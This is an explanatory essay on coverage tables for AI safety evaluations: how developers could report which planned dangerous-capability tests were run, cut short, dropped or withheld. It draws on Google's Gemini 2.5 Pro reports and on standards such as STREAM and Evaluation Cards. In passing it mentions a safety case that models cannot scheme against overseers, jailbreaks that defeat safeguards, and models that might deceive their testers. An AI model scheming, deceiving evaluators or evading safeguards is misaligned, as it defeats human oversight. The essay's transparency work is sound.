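# Coverage tables for AI safety testing: reporting which planned evaluations were run, cut short or dropped

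## What a coverage table shows that a list of results does not

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a document describing how it built and tested the model. Developers call this document a model card or a system card; the general name is model report. Much of a model report covers ordinary performance, such as scores in mathematics or coding. Another part covers safety and includes the results of the developer's safety evaluations. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a defined method and way of scoring.

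Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm. One may consist of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses, while another gives the model software tools and a simulated server to break into. Developers group these tests by risk domain, the type of harm they relate to. In 2025 Google used four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (CBRN); cybersecurity; machine learning research and development, where the concern is that AI could greatly speed up AI development; and deceptive alignment, where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight.

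A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy in its overview, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The framework requires the developer to test, and the developer reports the results publicly in a model report. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) described the dangerous-capability tests as "mandated by our Responsible Scaling Policy", the company's framework. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 groups the results of these tests under chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment.

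Suppose that a model report gives eight results on biological misuse and cyberattack, and all eight are reassuring because the model scored below the level that the developer treats as dangerous. The reader still does not know how many tests were planned. If the developer planned eight, the record is complete, but if it planned twelve, four results are missing, and the share of planned evaluations with a reassuring outcome could be anywhere from 67% (8/12) to 100%. If those four were the only tests in which the model had to carry out a cyberattack by itself, the report gives almost no evidence about that danger, however good the other eight results are.

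Real reports leave room for the same doubt. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said it would "report four different cyber evaluations in more depth". That figure counts the evaluations in the report, not how many Anthropic planned. Collecting published results from many developers does not supply the number planned either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes such a collection, covers only what can be derived from the published record.

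### The columns of the table

A coverage table has one row for every planned evaluation, giving its status and the reason for any gap. The seven-column layout below combines elements of *Evaluation Cards*, the planning proposal PREP-Eval and the reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), none of which contains the full layout.

The sample row, turned on its side to fit the page, uses material from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (version of 9 May 2025). The evaluation is RE-Bench, an open-source set of seven machine learning problems that each take a human practitioner several hours.

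| Column | What the developer enters | Sample row |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | The class of harm | Machine learning research and development |
| Evaluation | The name of the test | RE-Bench |
| Planned version and size | Which edition of the test, and how many items | Published benchmark, seven tasks |
| Status | Run, partly run, run on an earlier model, or dropped | Partly run: five of seven tasks |
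| Model tested | The exact version | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25) |
| Reason for any gap | Why the developer did less than it planned | Two tasks need internet access, which Google disallows for security reasons |
| Effect on the safety conclusion | What the gap does to the developer's judgement of risk | Not stated; Google judged one danger level not reached and another "likely" not reached on the strength of the five tasks |

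Google published no test plan, so the row uses the size of the benchmark instead. The rest of the row was already in Google's text, scattered over several pages, except the last entry. Google explained why it left out two tasks but not whether leaving them out weakened its conclusion.

The row also depends on which model the developer is releasing. In May 2025 Google released a newer version, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06), without repeating RE-Bench on it. Google reasoned that the May version was unlikely to reach the danger levels because the March version had stayed far enough below them. A coverage table for the May version would list RE-Bench as "run on an earlier model", with a note that the earlier run covered five of the seven tasks.

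The size column reveals losses that are easy to miss. Google described a new cybersecurity benchmark of 50 challenges from an outside vendor, but the totals in its results (8 easy, 28 medium, 12 hard) add up to 48, and the text gives no reason. Two missing challenges probably change little. In the same document, a one-sentence footnote explains that an older set of hacking challenges dropped from 81 to 76 because five of them needed the internet.

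Outsiders have already run into trouble because the information in the last column was missing. Google's report cites a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one argued that the company's models lacked the ability to scheme against their overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell from the related documents whether Google had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. An ordinary reader, who studies the documents less closely, is unlikely to work out what the evidence was for.

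### Not planned, not run, withheld

When a developer publishes no result for an evaluation, it may never have planned the evaluation, planned it but not run it, or run it and withheld the result. Readers easily mistake any of these for a test that went well. Google's May 2025 report is fairly candid, but it still takes some work to tell these four cases apart.

Google wrote that its own staff ran no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks, and that it had no dedicated evaluation for one of its two danger levels in machine learning research. Because these tests were not planned, they would have no row in a coverage table. To notice that they are missing, a reader has to compare the table with the safety framework and look for a domain or danger level that no row covers.

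A coverage table has a row for each planned evaluation that the developer did not run, with the status "dropped". Without a plan to compare against, readers would find it hard to identify these cases. For the May version of Gemini, Google entered "N/A" in three of its four risk domains. That could mean either that Google planned to repeat those tests and skipped them, or that it never planned to repeat them. The second is more likely, because Google's policy was to test at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability.

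Withheld results are a separate case, because the evidence exists. Google wrote that outside testers had also examined the model for CBRN risks, including chemistry, and that it was reporting "solely on internal evaluations". A coverage table would list the outside tests as "run" and mark their results separately as "withheld", so readers could see that the tests took place even though the results aren't public.

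The remaining evaluations are those that Google ran and reported as reassuring. Its framework defines critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, and the results table lists "CCL not reached" for every level. But Google also sets alert thresholds well below the critical levels as an early warning, and the March version had passed the one for help with cyberattacks. Google responded with plans for more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

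Each case calls for a different question to the developer. If a test was never planned, is the framework broad enough? If it was dropped, should the release have waited? If its result was withheld, who outside the company has seen it?

### A report missing altogether: Gemini 2.5 Pro

The results discussed above were not available when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The model came out without a model report, although Google had promised such reports more than once. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, traced the pledges to a White House meeting in July 2023, a G7 code of conduct that October and the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The White House pledge covered "the safety evaluations conducted", including those for dangerous capabilities where the company could responsibly disclose them.

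A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that the model had gone through pre-release testing and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental". As TIME later pointed out, Google had opened the model to all of its free users only days before. The newsletter Transformer concluded in *Google breaks its promises* that, without a model card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

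Google published the original version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, which was seven pages long, on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card listed evaluations under Google's safety framework among the work done before release, but gave no results for them. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Google might have released the model before finishing its tests, and might still not have finished them, or it might have finished and been holding the results back until the full launch. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

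Bankston, who followed these matters professionally, could not tell whether Google had not run the evaluations or had run them and withheld the results. The wording of the April card suggests that it withheld them, since Google dated the evaluations to before the release. But Google did not name the evaluations or state which were complete. A one-page coverage table on 25 March, even one without scores, would have settled the question.

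According to TIME, detailed results followed on 28 April in an updated 17-page document. People had therefore been using the model for more than a month before they could read about the cyber alert, the only finding that had led Google to change its plans. A longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers versions of the model up to 5 June and again lists every critical capability level as not reached. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the card's last update as 27 June.

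On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish evaluation reports on a fixed timetable, and name the agencies and outside testers involved, with the dates of their work. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. It conceded to TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release.

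Google has since changed its practice, though not necessarily because of the letter. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page now offers separate safety reports with full evaluation results, which the company summarises in its model cards. Other developers had similar lapses in 2025. OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days late and did not publish one for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

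### Selective reporting and innocent gaps

Such disputes stem from a suspicion of selective reporting, which means publishing some results and not others in a way that distorts the whole picture. McCaslin and colleagues give examples from other industries. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and tobacco companies funded scientists who favoured their product. These examples are warnings by analogy and do not establish that any AI developer has buried a dangerous result. McCaslin and colleagues also describe a milder practice in model reports. Some reports contain results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a way around the safeguards.

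Many gaps arise without bad intent. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluators working under intense time pressure, because developers write model reports to commercial schedules. A test with human experts may cost more than the safety team has left in its budget. Software that worked on the previous model may fail on the new one a week before launch. Google's security rules kept its models off the internet, which removed seven tasks from two sets of tests.

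A gap in testing can do harm even when its cause is innocent. Shortages of time and money probably affect long, elaborate evaluations most, and these are often the closest to real misuse. If they drop out, the remaining tests tend to be quick and cheap, and the published results give a distorted picture, much as they would if someone had left those evaluations out deliberately.

Developers sometimes drop a test because models have become worryingly good at it. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates stronger from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking problems, when it had thirty attempts at each. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic as writing that it could no longer use current benchmarks "to track capability progression". In July 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude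 Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were still "fully saturated" and that the company was relying on impressions instead. Retiring a saturated test is sensible, since running it again teaches the developer very little. But if the developer does not disclose that it retired the test, the next report has one fewer cyber result, and readers cannot know that the model had become too good at hacking for the test.

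## What reporting standards ask about gaps in testing

A developer that retires a test can choose whether to say so in its next model report. In August 2025, as McCaslin and colleagues observed, developers had no widely used standard for documenting dangerous-capability evaluations, so the choice was theirs. Researchers and governments have proposed several standards. None is a coverage table, but together they touch on most of the columns such a table would have. They give much more guidance on describing the tests in a report than on accounting for tests that were left out.

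### How STREAM works

The most detailed proposal is STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 in August 2025. Most of them work at METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research centre GovAI or Stanford University. STREAM covers benchmarks on chemical and biological ("ChemBio") misuse. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

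Version 1 does not fully cover red-teaming, in which experts try by hand to get dangerous help out of a model, or human uplift studies. In an uplift study, people attempt a difficult task, such as a laboratory protocol, with and without AI assistance, and the difference in their results measures how much the model helps. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of their criteria to apply to both methods but warn that these are not sufficient. An appendix offers provisional advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who have run them, but no grading criteria. This omission matters for reporting gaps in testing because uplift studies are long and costly, which makes them the kind of evaluation most likely to be cut short or dropped when time or money runs out.

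STREAM graders count only what appears in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details it published elsewhere. They also grade the reporting rather than the testing, so a developer that candidly describes a badly designed test can earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

The standard is based on a checklist that one of its authors, Luca Righetti, wrote for reading developers' test reports. Three lead authors extended the checklist independently and then merged their drafts. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies commented on the result. Five people also graded two model reports with a near-final version to see whether their scores would be similar. The finished version has 28 criteria in six groups.

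| Group | Number of criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would count as evidence for or against it, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards active, and the prompting and tools used to bring out the model's full ability |
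| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, likely improvements in the near future, the time available to weigh the results, and any disagreements |

For each criterion, a report earns 0.5 points if it contains everything listed under the "minimum", 1 point if it also contains all or most of the "full credit" details, and 0 otherwise. Graders score each reported evaluation separately, but they can apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole ChemBio section. The 28 criteria include alternatives for human and automated grading, and for tests with and without a human comparison group, so no ordinary test is scored on all of them. A written-answer test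 with human graders and a human comparison group is scored on 23.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They kept the half point to recognise developers who make an honest but incomplete effort.

### The criteria that bear on coverage

The number of questions a model was given is the easiest part of a gap to check. Criterion 2(i) requires a developer to report that number. For full credit, a developer that used only part of a longer test must also give the size of the original and explain how it chose the questions. The method of choosing matters because a shortened test can be better or worse than the original. Cutting a broad biology test down to the questions closest to weapons work could make it more relevant, while keeping only the hardest questions would make a model look weaker than it is.

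Google's account of its shortened RE-Bench run would satisfy this criterion if RE-Bench were a ChemBio benchmark. But 2(i) covers differences from the original test, not from the developer's plan. Suppose a developer plans to use 100 questions from a benchmark of 300 and runs only 60 before release. It can earn full credit by reporting "60 of 300" and describing how it picked them, without disclosing that it had planned to run 40 more.

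Criterion 3(i) covers the column for the model tested. The developer must identify the versions it tested and state whether any was identical to the deployed model and whether each had its full set of safeguards. If it tested only earlier or alternative versions, it must also estimate how their capabilities differ from the deployed model's to get full credit. There is no established method for this, so McCaslin and colleagues accept any reasonable attempt, such as comparing both models on a benchmark that isn't saturated, describing the differences in training, or just giving a short qualitative judgement.

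That estimate matters whenever a developer relies on tests of an earlier model, as Google did for its May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier results are reassuring only if the newer model's gain in capability is smaller than the gap between the earlier model and the danger levels. Readers need a figure or description of the gain to judge whether it is.

Developers often run the same test several times with different tools, prompts or safeguards. A developer that publishes only the mildest result can truthfully mark the test as run without telling readers about the worse ones. Criterion 4(iii) addresses this, but McCaslin and colleagues give two slightly different versions of it. In the main text, the minimum is to report the results of runs with major safety-relevant variations, or to state that there were none. Full credit requires summary figures, or an explanation if the developer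 tried no variations.

The appendix, written to help outsiders grade reports, goes further. For full credit, the developer must state explicitly whether the report contains the "highest" (most concerning) score obtained under any condition, and whether it checked for test material in the model's training data. The same report could therefore get a full point under the main text and half a point under the appendix. The appendix version is better for a coverage table because it also covers runs that do not appear in the report.

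Criterion 6(ii) relates to the last column, the effect of a gap on the safety conclusion. The developer must state what results would have changed its conclusion, particularly to a higher risk rating. For full credit, it must also say whether it pre-registered those conditions, which means recording them before testing, either publicly or with a credible third party. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, a fictional developer told the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it would raise its rating if at least three of five conditions held. One condition was a score above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another was an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices.

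A rule like this makes it easy to judge how much missing tests matter. If the developer dropped the tests behind two of the five conditions, the rating would rise only if all three remaining conditions held. The developer could note this in one line in the last column.

Under STREAM's definitions, a developer that must "state whether" it did something can comply by stating that it did not. A developer that admits to having pre-registered nothing can therefore get full credit on 6(ii). This fits the aim of grading candour rather than practice, but it means that full credit does not prove pre-registration.

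A few parts of STREAM resemble the column for reasons in a coverage table. A developer can still earn full credit if it explains why it made no attempt to get around a model's safeguards, left its automated grader unchecked, tried no alternative conditions or used no human comparison group. In the model answer on human comparisons, for example, the fictional developer explains that American export controls would have required it to restrict who took part and wait 6 to 12 months for approvals. Applying the same rule to an entire evaluation that was not run would produce a row of a coverage table, but STREAM has no such rule.

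### A dropped test costs no points

A STREAM grader works from a finished report and gives a set of marks to each ChemBio benchmark evaluation in it. The grader therefore can't mark an evaluation that the developer planned but dropped and never mentioned.

STREAM creates a small incentive, surely unintended, for developers to leave out their weakest evaluations. A developer might plan six benchmarks, document five thoroughly, and run the sixth in a hurry on an earlier model, with an unchecked automated grader and no human comparison. Reporting the sixth would add several zeros and half points to an otherwise excellent record, which the developer could avoid by reporting only the other five.

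Some of STREAM's criteria could still help readers notice missing tests or results. For full credit on criterion 6(i), a developer must describe any important influences on its conclusion other than the reported evaluations. The model answer mentions 12 threat scenarios that the fictional developer tested internally but could not safely describe in public. So a report should at least mention a withheld result that shaped its conclusion, and STREAM lets developers keep dangerous details private as long as an independent party attests to them. Criterion 6(v), on disagreements, could reveal that a test ended too early. In its model answer, a staff member wanted another four to six weeks of red-teaming before the decision. Criterion 1(i) requires the developer to describe the threats it is worried about, so a reader can check whether each one has a test.

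These provisions let the developer decide which influences were "important" and which disagreements were "notable". They also work better for withheld results than for dropped tests. A dropped test produced no result, so it could not have influenced the conclusion, and a developer could leave it out of its answer to 6(i) in good faith. McCaslin and colleagues concede a related weakness in requirements that hold only "when applicable". They expect that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored one.

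Version 1 probably could not have done better within its scope, because an outsider with a single document cannot deduct points for a test they don't know about. They would need a dated list of planned evaluations to compare the document with, which the proposal PREP-Eval would provide.

McCaslin and colleagues planned to revise STREAM as the science matured, and thought it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Version 1 was still current in October 2025 and still covered only ChemBio benchmarks, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which applies it to three model reports from that spring. A developer can use most of the version 1 criteria to describe its cyber tests, but it has to adapt them itself and should tell readers that it did.

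### Two rows for one test: before and after safeguards

STREAM requires developers to disclose whether a model's safeguards were on during a test. It recommends testing both with and without safeguards but doesn't require it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should always do both. A coverage table would then have two rows where many model reports give one result.

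A pre-mitigation model is one that has no safeguards and refuses no request. Developers often train a model for safety and for other goals at the same time, so such a version may never exist in normal development. In that case, the developer has to build a "helpful-only" version just for testing. The post-mitigation model is the one users interact with, trained to refuse dangerous requests and often combined with filters.

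Testing without safeguards gives an idea of the harm somebody could do after stealing the model or finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that defeats the safeguards. Testing with safeguards shows how well they withstand the attacks the testers thought of. Neither test gives an upper limit on the danger, since people keep finding new attacks and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. But together, the two results can guide a release decision that neither could guide alone. Bowen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes.

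| | Model with safeguards refuses dangerous requests | Model with safeguards often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found without safeguards | Probably safe as an online service and even for open release | Perhaps safe to release now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found without safeguards | Perhaps safe as a restricted online service; the developer must guard the model against theft | The developer must strengthen the safeguards before any release |

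To illustrate the point, Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for models with safeguards to answer. To test the safeguards, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each of the four models complied.

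OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the chemistry questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A report with just the chemistry scores would have hidden that difference. If only the compliance rates had been reported, o1 would have looked similar to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got just 45% of the chemistry questions right. The 39 requests are a small sample, and Bowen and colleagues don't present the figures as a verdict on any of the models, but the example shows how much a reader can miss when a report leaves out one of the rows.

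A developer might object that one good argument for safety is enough. If the model can do nothing dangerous even without safeguards, the safeguards make no difference to this release, and testing can stop. Bowen and colleagues answer that tests should also inform later decisions. A developer that measures refusals on a harmless model learns whether its safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. That seems a good reason to run both tests, but a weaker reason to count a missing test against the current release. The coverage table can record the decision without settling the dispute. A developer that planned both tests and stopped after reassuring results from the model without safeguards would mark the remaining row "dropped" and give those results as the reason.

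A second objection is that an unguarded model is a security risk, because somebody could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this. They also accept that their proposal mainly addresses misuse and does little about models that might deceive their testers.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two ChemBio tests. They suspect that retraining a model to stop refusing can also make it less capable. If that's right, a developer that tests only the version without safeguards may underestimate what the released model can do.

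### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are separate proposals that share an author, Ruchira Dhar of the University of Copenhagen. EvalCards, from November 2025, is a format for a short summary of how a developer evaluated one model. Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, is an online system that gathers published results for thousands of models and flags missing information.

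In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a card to address the problems they found. The card lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages tested, and the results of capability and safety evaluations with their metrics and prompting. A separate section covers risk assessments by outsiders and lists the evaluator's name, the risk, the result and a link to a report on the same version of the model.

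They tried the format on three models, filling in each card from public documents and entering "N.A" where they could not find the information. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, they found no specific safety evaluations, so the safety section reads "N.A" throughout. The safety section for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the same, although Google had written that an internal safety committee reviewed the model, without giving concrete findings. If that review included a defined test, a coverage table would have a row for it marked "run", with the result "withheld". Qwen would have no rows unless its developer disclosed a plan. Entering "N.A" for both models hides this difference, much as Google's own "N/A" entries did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

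In the same exercise, Dhar and colleagues went through the benchmarks that Qwen's developer cited and could list only 63 languages that the tests covered. They could see the shortfall because the developer had announced that the model's training covered 119 languages. Developers rarely give readers a number like this to compare safety tests against.

Dhar and colleagues also want every card to come with a procedure for challenging its claims, including a form, a responsible team and deadlines for a response. A reader who suspected that a test was missing could use this procedure to ask about it. They do not want the format to require expensive extra evaluations, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the format helps readers in practice.

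*Evaluation Cards* draws on 730 recommendations that the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, extracted from 52 papers, and on interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. It sorts the recommendations into five stages: design, preparation before a run, execution, later maintenance, and publication. A list of planned evaluations would belong in the first two stages, which include pre-registration and the test protocol. The framework's appendix also has items on unreported runs on previous versions and on restricted publication. These items are the parts of the framework closest to the status column and the "withheld" mark.

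The online system covers less than the framework because it draws only on the published record. Its designers leave commitments made before a run, pilot runs and mid-run changes to pre-registration systems. They chose this approach because developers have largely ignored earlier schemes that required them to fill in new forms by hand. But it means the system cannot identify tests that developers dropped without saying so.

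The system can measure how patchy the published record is. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks of all kinds and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so when a developer leaves a result out, a reader usually cannot find it elsewhere.

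One of the system's measures, completeness, is the share of documentation fields that have an entry for a benchmark. The median is 10.7%. Completeness does not measure whether a developer reported all its tests, so a benchmark could score 100% even if the developer ran five others on the same model and did not mention them.

Two features of *Evaluation Cards* would still improve a coverage table. The first is its naming system, which identifies the benchmark family, the particular benchmark, the part of it used and the scoring rule behind each score. With names this precise, a developer couldn't pass off an easier part of a test as the whole. The second is a field that records whether a benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or superseded. Developers could use it to note the retirement of a saturated test, but filling it in is optional.

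### Audit Cards and the Canadian guidance

Also in 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards, which describe the circumstances of an evaluation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, evaluators would report limits on their resources, such as computing power and access to data, and any independent review of their work. Many tests go unfinished because of such limits, so an Audit Card completed honestly would help fill in the coverage table's column for reasons.

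Government guidance is broader and less exact. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by an international network of such institutes. The guidance is for everyone who evaluates AI models, including developers, government agencies and independent researchers. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose of an evaluation and the uses it applies to, the method, the model version and settings, the limits on interpreting the results, and any conflicts of interest. None of these points covers tests that evaluators planned but didn't run.

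The advice on uncertainty does apply to tests that end early. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, the 95% confidence interval. If the evaluator had stopped after 40 questions, with 33 correct, the same calculation would give roughly 68% to 91%. The score would hardly change, but it would be much less precise. This range accounts only for chance, so the true rate could easily lie outside it if the evaluator skipped the hardest questions.

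ISED wants evaluators to disclose as much as they can but to withhold datasets with dangerous content, methods for defeating safeguards, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. For private datasets, evaluators should at least describe how they built and checked the questions. How much to reveal depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse a model, trusted bodies such as government institutes may get more under controls, and the developer may need full details of any weakness to fix it. A developer could similarly publish a short version of a row in a coverage table and give a government institute a longer one.

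One weakness of the seven-column layout is that it has no column for the evaluator's identity or relationship to the developer. Dhar and colleagues want the name of any outside evaluator, *Evaluation Cards* records whether a result comes from the developer or a third party, and ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship to the developer. A developer should probably add the evaluator's name to the "Evaluation" column, since an outside test that never took place raises different questions from an internal one.

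### The standards against the columns of the table

The comparison below leaves out Audit Cards, which mostly concern the background to a test, and the proposal by Bowen and colleagues, which affects only the model tested. That proposal would require one row for the model with safeguards and one without. The status row in the comparison has the least in it. Developers who adopt any of these standards can use its wording for most of a coverage table, but they have to add the status marks themselves, along with the list of planned tests needed to interpret them.

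| Column of the coverage table | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | *Evaluation Cards* | EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | Canadian guidance, by ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Chemical and biological only, with the specific threat | Risk notes attached to benchmarks | The safety feature or risk evaluated | The risk or opportunity that the test addresses |
| Evaluation | Purpose, format, grading and a sample question | Benchmark, part used and scoring rule | Benchmark, metric and prompting | Purpose, method and dataset |
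| Planned version and size | Items used and items in the original test, but not the number planned | Precise name of the test; plans left to pre-registration | Languages and types of input tested, but no plan | Description of the dataset, but no plan |
| Status | None for a dropped test | Appendix items on unreported runs; no dropped tests in the online system | "N.A" for anything not public | None |
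| Model tested | Version, safeguards, and estimated difference from the deployed model | Model names matched across sources | Model named on the card; outside assessments tied to its version | Version and settings |
| Reason for any gap | Only for steps missing from a reported test | Optional note that a benchmark is deprecated or superseded | No field, though footnotes could hold one | Only for what to withhold |
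| Effect on the safety conclusion | Which tests counted most and what would have changed the conclusion | No field in the online system | None | General limits on interpretation |

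## Listing the planned evaluations before testing begins

Suppose a safety team plans to run ten evaluations on a new model. It finishes eight, stops the ninth after an alarming first day, and never starts the tenth because a contractor is late. If the team writes its coverage table after the release, it may well list only the eight, all marked "run". This can happen without dishonesty, because the people writing the report may never have heard of the tenth evaluation, and those who stopped the ninth may remember it as a trial run. A list dated before testing would include all ten, whatever happened afterwards.

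Readers of current model reports have no list of the evaluations that were planned. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) reviewed recent reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found very little about why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported, or whether they ran others and left them out. The usual reason for choosing a benchmark was its popularity.

Waiting until after testing to choose which version of an experiment to report can change the conclusion. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number just seen. Combining nine models, three background instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On the index used, zero means no anchoring, and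 people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero to above one. By picking among the versions, a researcher could report that models anchor much as people do, or that they don't anchor at all.

Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models anchor. The experiment is also behavioural research rather than safety testing. But a team testing for dangerous capabilities makes the same kinds of choices about prompts, settings and scoring, and a low score is the convenient result for a company about to release a model.

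### Where the rows come from

None of the standards compared above gives a procedure for compiling the list. A developer can build the list from its safety framework, its threat models, the previous model's report and its agreements with outside evaluators.

The list of planned evaluations starts with the safety framework because it sets out the risks the developer has promised to test for. Each danger level in each risk domain should have at least one row in the table. A developer that works through its framework level by level will find a gap like Google's missing machine learning evaluation while there is still time to design a test.

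A threat model describes who could cause a particular harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers turn threat models into tests. Developers identify the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safer stand-ins for the dangerous activity), and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, they take some action, such as holding back the release. Each proxy task becomes a row in the coverage table.

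Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the model would need the skill it tests to do real damage. A model that can't find a flaw in a server's software might still get in by tricking an employee into giving up a password, so the plan needs a row for each route. Developers also test for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and these tests need rows too.

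Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can always show that they have thought of every threat. They think developers may be able to do so for misuse by people, with enough help from experts in the field. It is much harder for an AI system acting by itself, which might find a route that no human had considered. They want developers to publish and justify the assumption that their threat modelling is complete, and regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate. A coverage table doesn't depend on regulators doing this. If the developer publishes its threat models with the list of planned evaluations, leaving out any that would give attackers ideas, readers can look for threats that have no row in the table.

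The developer should then add every evaluation from the previous model's report to the table. If it doesn't intend to repeat one, it keeps the row, marks it "dropped" and gives the reason, for instance that the test is saturated. This stretches the meaning of "planned" a little, but without the rule a developer could drop a test without reporting it, just by not planning it for the new model.

The remaining rows list tests by outside evaluators, including those that a government institute or a contractor has agreed to run and those for which the developer has promised access. Each row should name the evaluator and state when it is due to receive the model. A recorded date would have shown whether the UK AI Security Institute's late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was a delay or had been planned from the start.

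Every row also needs to state which version of the model the developer plans to test. Carro and colleagues suggest that developers decide in advance which tests will track progress during development and which they will save for the finished model. A developer that has written "finished model" in its plan can't later claim that it intended to test a two-month-old checkpoint.

### How much one row should cover

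The amount of testing each row covers affects what readers can learn from the table. Google's two sets of hacking challenges lost seven challenges between them. If a single row for the whole risk domain read "Cybersecurity: partly run", readers could not tell whether seven challenges were lost or seventy. One row per challenge would mean 131 rows for cybersecurity alone, and few people would find the seven that matter. Two rows, one for each set, reading "48 of 50" and "76 of 81", would show how many challenges each set lost.

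A test suite is a sensible default for each row, but some suites need splitting. Suppose a developer runs 36 of 48 challenges and leaves out the twelve hard ones. "Partly run: 36 of 48" is accurate but misleading, because the hard challenges are the best evidence about a serious attack. As a practical rule, everything in a row should share one status and one reason for it, and should bear on the same danger level. Under this rule, tests with and without safeguards also need separate rows.

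The developer can list different prompts and settings in the size column, for example "three prompts, two sets of tools, five attempts each", as long as it reports the results for all of them. Vaccaro proposes the same rule for research papers, with researchers defining the range of variations in advance and reporting everything in it. If researchers commit to three models and report all three, their results are much stronger evidence than if they try six and report only the three that "worked".

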